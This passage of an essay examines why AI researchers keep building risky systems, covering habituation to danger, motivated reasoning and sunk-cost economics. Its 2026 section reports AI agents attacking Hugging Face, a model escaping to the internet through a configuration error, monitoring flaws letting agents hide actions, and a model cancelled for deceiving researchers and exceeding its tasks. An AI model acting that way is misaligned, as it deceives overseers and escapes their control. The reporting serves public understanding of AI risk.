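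But a reason found late can still be a good one. Chinese labs are much closer to the leading American ones than they were in 2015, so people could honestly have started to worry about them since then. Altman's argument about Google was also about a rival, so the competitor has changed more than the reasoning. And Amodei has since proposed an agreement with authoritarian states, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares would expect from someone who took both dangers seriously. The accusation is more convincing against a researcher who would give another reason if China stopped.

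### Getting used to danger

People can also come to accept a risk without arguing themselves into it. *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Research on Workplace Injuries?* (Seabury, Reville and colleagues, 2005) reviews studies of construction workers and of railway staff who couple and uncouple train cars. Both groups tended to underestimate the dangers of their routine tasks. The construction workers overestimated the dangers of tasks they rarely did, and the railway staff overestimated the dangers of tasks with a dangerous reputation. Similarly, 915 workers surveyed on eight Norwegian oil platforms most often associated risk with disasters and major accidents rather than with their everyday work.

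Training a new model has become routine at an AI lab, so this research suggests that staff may underestimate its dangers. Extinction, by contrast, is the kind of dramatic event that people tend to find frightening. A researcher could worry about superintelligence in general without worrying about this week's training run.

Seabury and colleagues report that workers who have repeatedly faced a hazard without harm also become more confident that they can control it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA had treated earlier successful flights with the same fault as evidence that it could accept the fault again. AI researchers could make a similar mistake. No model so far has killed everyone, but that is weak evidence that a model capable of doing so would be safe. The attacks by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 may have made some staff less complacent.

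People are also bad at adding up repeated risks. In one study that Seabury and colleagues cite, the median participant put the chance of a man infecting a woman with HIV at 5 per cent for one encounter with a condom, 10 per cent for ten encounters and 20 per cent for a hundred. If 5 per cent were right for one encounter, the chance would be 40.1 per cent for ten and 99.4 per cent for a hundred. Someone who reasons like this could easily judge each new model separately, a mistake Häggström warns against.

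Habituation might also let people live with conflicting beliefs. Karagözoğlu (2013) models a mind with two parts that respond to different kinds of information, where the discomfort they cause by disagreeing can fade with repetition. This model would describe a researcher who sincerely fears AI when she discusses it and forgets the fear when she works. It is only a mathematical model, but it fits people who admit the danger better than Akerlof and Dickens's model does, because it doesn't require them to stop believing in the danger.

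Whole professions can get used to a level of risk. Yudkowsky and Soares quote the legal scholars Hyman and Silver on anaesthetists, who lost between 1 and 10 of every 10,000 patients in the 1950s. The rate stayed about the same for more than two decades, although anaesthetists studied safety extensively. Hyman and Silver think that anaesthetists had grown used to the rate because it was excellent by the standards of health care, and had come to see each death as an unpreventable tragedy. Yudkowsky and Soares write that simple monitoring standards in the 1980s cut the death rate by a factor of a hundred. Other estimates of the improvement are much smaller, but the rate could clearly have been lower.

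AI researchers may have a similar problem with comparisons. A colleague who puts the risk at 10 per cent sounds moderate beside one who puts it at 50, but bridge engineers tolerate only a tiny fraction of either risk. Anaesthetists, though, were not risking their own lives. They could also count deaths and improve, while people who build superintelligence may not get a second attempt.

Bridge engineers can also base their estimates on measurements and long experience. The physicists who worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere had never seen one explode, but they knew enough physics to calculate that ignition was very unlikely. Nobody can do an equivalent calculation for superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an unreliable estimate of risk can be too low as easily as too high. Engineers normally wouldn't open a bridge if they couldn't calculate whether it would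 stand.

### Two scientists who denied a danger they faced

Expertise and personal exposure do not reliably stop people from denying a danger in their own work. Thomas Midgley, the chemist who developed leaded petrol, had to stop work in 1923 to recover from lead poisoning. In 1924, after workers making the lead additive had died, he washed his hands in the additive in front of reporters and inhaled its vapour to try to show that it was safe. He was then an executive of the company that sold it. Given his illness, an honest mistake is hard to believe, but he may have been lying to protect the business rather than deceiving himself.

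Fisher is a better example of motivated reasoning, because he kept smoking while he disputed the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. He argued that a gene might make people both enjoy tobacco and develop the disease. This was a legitimate objection to a simple correlation, and a statistician with no stake in it could have raised it. But Fisher enjoyed smoking, and the tobacco industry paid him as a consultant, so he had motives to find the objection more convincing than it was.

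Smoking probably didn't cause Fisher's colon cancer, though *Making Sense of the Death Race* suggests that he may have died of his own mistake. Long-term smokers get the disease 39 per cent more often than non-smokers, which implies that smoking causes about 39 of every 139 cases among them, or 28 per cent.

Midgley and Fisher are also famous because they denied dangers that were real. Experts who correctly dismissed a false alarm are mostly forgotten, so these two cases can't show how often experts deceive themselves.

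### When the critics have motives too

People who warn about AI have motives to believe in the danger, just as people who build it have motives not to. Yudkowsky and Soares have written a book about the danger, and Yudkowsky has spent decades on the subject. A safety researcher might lose her funding if the problem turned out to be easy. An academic who has called the subject science fiction would be embarrassed if the danger proved real.

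Selection also affects both sides. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5 per cent. The average among researchers in the 2023 survey was 16.2 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend, and partly to differences in wording and more than two years of progress in AI. The audience as a group had no AI jobs to protect, but that does not make its high estimate more reliable.

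Having a motive for a belief doesn't prove the belief false. A tobacco executive who says that a rival's cigarettes are harmful has a commercial motive for saying so, and is right. If a researcher believes that AI is safe because the value of her shares depends on it, AI may still be safe, and only evidence about AI can settle whether it is.

A researcher's motives affect how much others should learn from what she says about the danger of her work. If she would call the risk small whether or not it was, her reassurance is very weak evidence. A warning from her is stronger evidence, because she has reasons to avoid giving it. It is weaker at a lab where colleagues admire people who worry, and where an employee who thinks the danger is exaggerated might find it harder to say so than to give a warning.

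## Sunk costs and the difficulty of stopping

A researcher can judge the danger of her work accurately and still carry on because of what she has already put into it. If that is her real reason, the rationality premise doesn't hold for her. But people who say they have come too far to stop sometimes have a good reason to continue.

### When past spending matters

The sunk-cost error is to count money, time or reputation that no later choice can recover as a reason to go on. Suppose a project has a chance *p* of working and would then be worth *V*. Finishing it costs a further *r*, and abandoning it costs *k*. It makes sense to continue when

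*p* × *V* − *r* > −*k*.

The amount already spent does not appear, because it is the same whatever happens next.

Suppose a lab has spent $9 billion on a model and needs another $1 billion to finish it. The model will earn $4 billion if it works and nothing if it doesn't. If its chance of working is still 20 per cent, finishing it brings in $0.8 billion on average and costs $1 billion, so the lab should stop. A manager who finishes it anyway to avoid wasting the $9 billion is making the sunk-cost error.

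If the same $9 billion of work has instead raised the chance of success to 75 per cent, finishing still costs $1 billion but brings in $3 billion on average. The lab should go on, even though it will probably never earn back what it spent. A newcomer would be right not to start, because it would have to spend the whole $10 billion and, without the lab's earlier work, would face much worse odds.

Stopping can also cost money. If the lab would have to pay $0.5 billion to cancel contracts, it should finish the model even at a 20 per cent chance of success, because finishing would lose it $0.2 billion on average, while stopping would lose it $0.5 billion.

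*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) credits Thomas Edison with reasoning correctly about sunk costs in the 1880s. His lamp factory was running below capacity, and making 25 per cent more lamps would add only 2 per cent to its costs. He made the extra lamps and sold them in Europe for far more than the added cost. An AI lab that has already paid for a data centre is in a similar position, since another training run costs it little beyond electricity and staff time. This lowers the cost of finishing a dangerous model without making the model any safer.

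### Experiments on throwing good money after bad

Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer randomly assigned buyers of season tickets at a university theatre to pay the normal price of $15, or a reduced price of $13 or $8. Over the first five plays, those who paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average, while each discount group used 3.3. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. The study had only 54 buyers, and price made no significant difference over the whole season. The first-half result came from a separate test for a difference in one direction only, so it is fairly weak evidence.

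Their best-known questionnaire produced a much larger effect. Students imagined running an airline that had put $10 million into a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90 per cent complete, a competitor launched a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 chose to spend the last 10 per cent of the money. Another 60 students considered spending $1 million on the same plane with nothing yet invested, and only 10 chose to.

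Students who had already put money into the plane also rated its chance of financial success higher, at 41 per cent, compared with 34 per cent among those who had not. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether this optimism led people to continue or followed from their decision to continue. Either way, past spending can distort what people believe as well as what they do. Students who had taken economics courses were no less prone to the sunk cost effect, at least on a question about which of two ski trips to take.

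When a version of the airline question described somebody else's company, the share who would finish the plane fell from 85 per cent to 64. This fits research on escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing choice that one is responsible for. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students play executives dividing research money between parts of a company. Some made the first investment themselves, and others took over after somebody else had made it. Staw then told some students that the investment had gone well and others that it had gone badly, and asked them all to invest again. Students whose own first choice had failed put more into the same option than students whose own first choice had succeeded.

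Later attempts to repeat Staw's experiment have had mixed results. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021) found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in more promising projects. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists that failed replication and one mixed result from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), with plans registered in advance, found partial support.

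The broader sunk-cost effect has held up better. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined about 100 results. For decisions about whether to continue a project, the average effect was 0.44 standard deviations, which means a typical person who had already put money into a project was keener to continue than about two-thirds of people who had not. The results varied widely, though, and most of the studies used hypothetical scenarios, often with students. In one computer game about hunting for treasure, most players ignored what they had already spent. Some researchers also suspect that people like to finish things, which would explain the airline answers even if wasted money played no part.

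Roth and colleagues found that the sunk cost effect on projects was stronger when a long time had passed between one investment and the next, which suggests that it could be strong in a company that has been building towards superintelligence for ten years. But the effect seemed weaker among people who weren't students, so it may be weaker among lab leaders.

Most of this research is also about projects that are going badly. The leading labs are doing very well commercially, so their leaders have no failed investment to justify. Escalation is more likely with something that isn't working, such as a failing plan for keeping AI under control. A founder who has promised for years that her lab will make AI safe might respond to a string of alarming tests by putting even more into the same plan.

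### What a lab would lose by stopping

Lab leaders have spent a great deal that they can't recover, but stopping would also cost them things they still have.

| | Sunk, so no reason to go on | A real cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Money already paid, and payments the lab owes whatever it does | Cancellation charges, and lost income that would have paid the bills |
| Valuation | What investors paid for their shares | The fall in the price at which they could still sell |
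| Career | Years spent learning the work | Lower pay elsewhere, and shares that have not yet vested |
| Public identity | Promises and speeches already made | Embarrassment, and the loss of friends and influence |

Anthropic's roughly $895 billion of commitments are a weaker reason to continue than their size suggests. Any part that the company must pay whether or not it trains new models should not affect the decision, even if it hasn't paid it yet, and any part that it could avoid by stopping is a reason to stop. Anthropic might also rent spare computing to others, so even the money it has already paid is not entirely sunk. The commitments favour continuing mainly because the company needs income from new models to meet them. A lab that stopped developing models could still sell the ones it had, at least until customers moved to something better.

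People can also take on commitments to make themselves hard to stop. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who hoped to have new plants well under construction before protesters could challenge their licences. By then, he said, "no one in their right mind will stop us". He was relying on other people to make the sunk-cost error. Regulators could face the same problem if they wait until a country has built its economy around AI data centres.

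A company's valuation depends on expected profit, so an owner who loses it loses something real, as does an employee who forfeits unvested shares. Coxon's unvested Anthropic shares were therefore a cost of leaving. He could keep his OpenAI shares, so they gave him no reason to stay in the industry, except that his resignation might lower their price.

Someone who carries on to avoid such losses is not making the sunk-cost error. If she thinks the losses outweigh the danger, the preference premise is false of her. Jones's formulas give a rough estimate of how much danger they could outweigh. With a risk aversion of 2, a founder whose spending would fall from $4 million a year to $400,000 for the rest of her life should accept an added 1.3 per cent chance of death to prevent it. An engineer whose spending would fall from $200,000 to $100,000 should accept 2.9 per cent. So the losses from stopping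 can explain why people run a small risk, or why they stay when they think their own work adds little to a large one, but not why a founder would add ten percentage points to her own chance of dying.

Reputation is harder to measure than money. Altman, Musk and Amodei have spent years telling the public why they, in particular, should build AI. A founder who decided she had been wrong would have to admit it to employees who joined because they believed her. Staw's experiment weakly suggests that she would find this harder than a successor would. That is one reason to let people who did not start the project, such as the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, decide whether to stop it.

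### Why anyone began

Sunk costs cannot explain why anyone founded the first labs, because no one had yet invested anything in them. In 2015, Altman and Musk would have lost almost nothing by deciding not to start OpenAI. They may have started it out of optimism or fear of Google.

The founders of later labs had at least invested in their careers. Amodei and his co-founders had spent years at OpenAI, and Sutskever had spent even longer in AI research. But they gave up positions at a leading company to start again, which would have been hard for people who couldn't bear to waste an investment. Musk founded xAI in 2023, years after leaving OpenAI.

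A founder can check her motives by imagining that somebody has just given her the lab, with its current staff, computers and debts. If she would still want to run it, sunk costs are not her reason for continuing. People who founded labs recently faced a similar choice, and they decided to enter the race with even fewer resources. This suggests that sunk costs are at most an additional reason for those who began earlier.

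### What the labs stopped in 2026

If labs could not bear to interrupt what they had begun, they would not have stopped anything in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both did.

OpenAI's first pause followed the July attack in which its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the pause more narrowly, as the table below shows. On 31 August, Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

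| What stopped | For how long | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning for models it meant to release (August) | Two weeks | On 28 August it also began its largest planned training run, which it had held back |
| Anthropic's riskier reinforcement-learning environments, and outside tests of its models' hacking ability (summer) | Several weeks for the environments | By mid-November Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2 |
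| OpenAI's training and internal use of its most capable models (20 September) | 11 days | Both resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra (planned for October) | Cancelled | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and cut off its models' internet access before resuming training.

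OpenAI announced the restart three weeks later, on 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had described weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

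These pauses are weak evidence against the sunk-cost explanation, because when a pause ends the lab still has the models, staff and data centres it has paid for. A pause does leave computing idle. Anthropic's commitments for the next year come to about $190 million a day, so a lab with similar bills would waste about $2 billion if it did nothing for 11 days. The real cost would be lower because customers would still be using much of the computing, and a company worth more than a trillion dollars could afford it.

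OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because the company had already paid to develop the model and would have been tempted to sell it anyway if it could not accept wasted spending. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model did not meet safety standards. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization".

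OpenAI may have lost less than "cancelled" suggests, since it could have reused much of the work in GPT-6.2. Customers also dislike a model that exceeds its instructions, so the decision may have had a commercial motive rather than fear of extinction. The replacement arrived seven weeks later. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reported that it was the company's first public model with a "high" rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stricter filters.

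Anthropic may have gone further in the autumn. The repost of Amodei's November essay is titled *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. If the title is accurate, this would be a more serious pause than the summer one, since no new model can begin without pretraining, though it would still have an end date.

By December 2026, labs had shown that they could interrupt training and give up a particular release, but no frontier lab had given up building more powerful models. Sunk costs could explain this, but competition from rivals and the costs of a long stop would explain it equally well.

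### The physicists who stayed at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project continued after the original reason for it had disappeared. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany would not. That December, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Nearly everyone else stayed, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test.

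In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat recalled the reasons colleagues gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and these scientists would discuss the bomb's use only after the test. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared leaving would damage their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

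None of these reasons is the sunk-cost error. Curiosity is a reason to want the result, a damaged career is a consequence of stopping, and the war with Japan gave the bomb a new purpose. Someone may have adopted that purpose because it let him continue, but people really were dying in that war.

Richard Feynman's explanation is closer to momentum than to sunk costs. He said in a 1981 BBC interview that he had joined the Manhattan Project because of the German threat, and that when Germany was defeated it never occurred to him to reconsider. Robert Wilson, who led a research division at Los Alamos, later could not understand why he had not left when Germany surrendered. He could say only that the idea had not been in the air. Neither man describes weighing what he had already put in. Both describe never deciding whether to continue, which still conflicts with the assumption that they were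 acting rationally.

Past spending did weigh on the politicians. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed the American war economy, warned President Roosevelt that the Manhattan Project had cost nearly $2 billion and would face relentless investigation if it failed. The money could not be recovered, but the officials who had approved it could still avoid that investigation by producing a bomb that worked.

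The physicists had less reason to stop than an AI researcher who fears for her own life. But the labs' stated reasons for building AI have not disappeared the way the German threat did. If every rival agreed to stop and outsiders could verify it, people who say they build AI only because of the race would be where the physicists were when Germany surrendered.

Rotblat's departure gave his colleagues little reason to reconsider, because he agreed not to tell them why he was leaving. He let them believe he was going because he was worried about his wife, whom the war had trapped in Poland. Coxon, by contrast, told everyone why he resigned.
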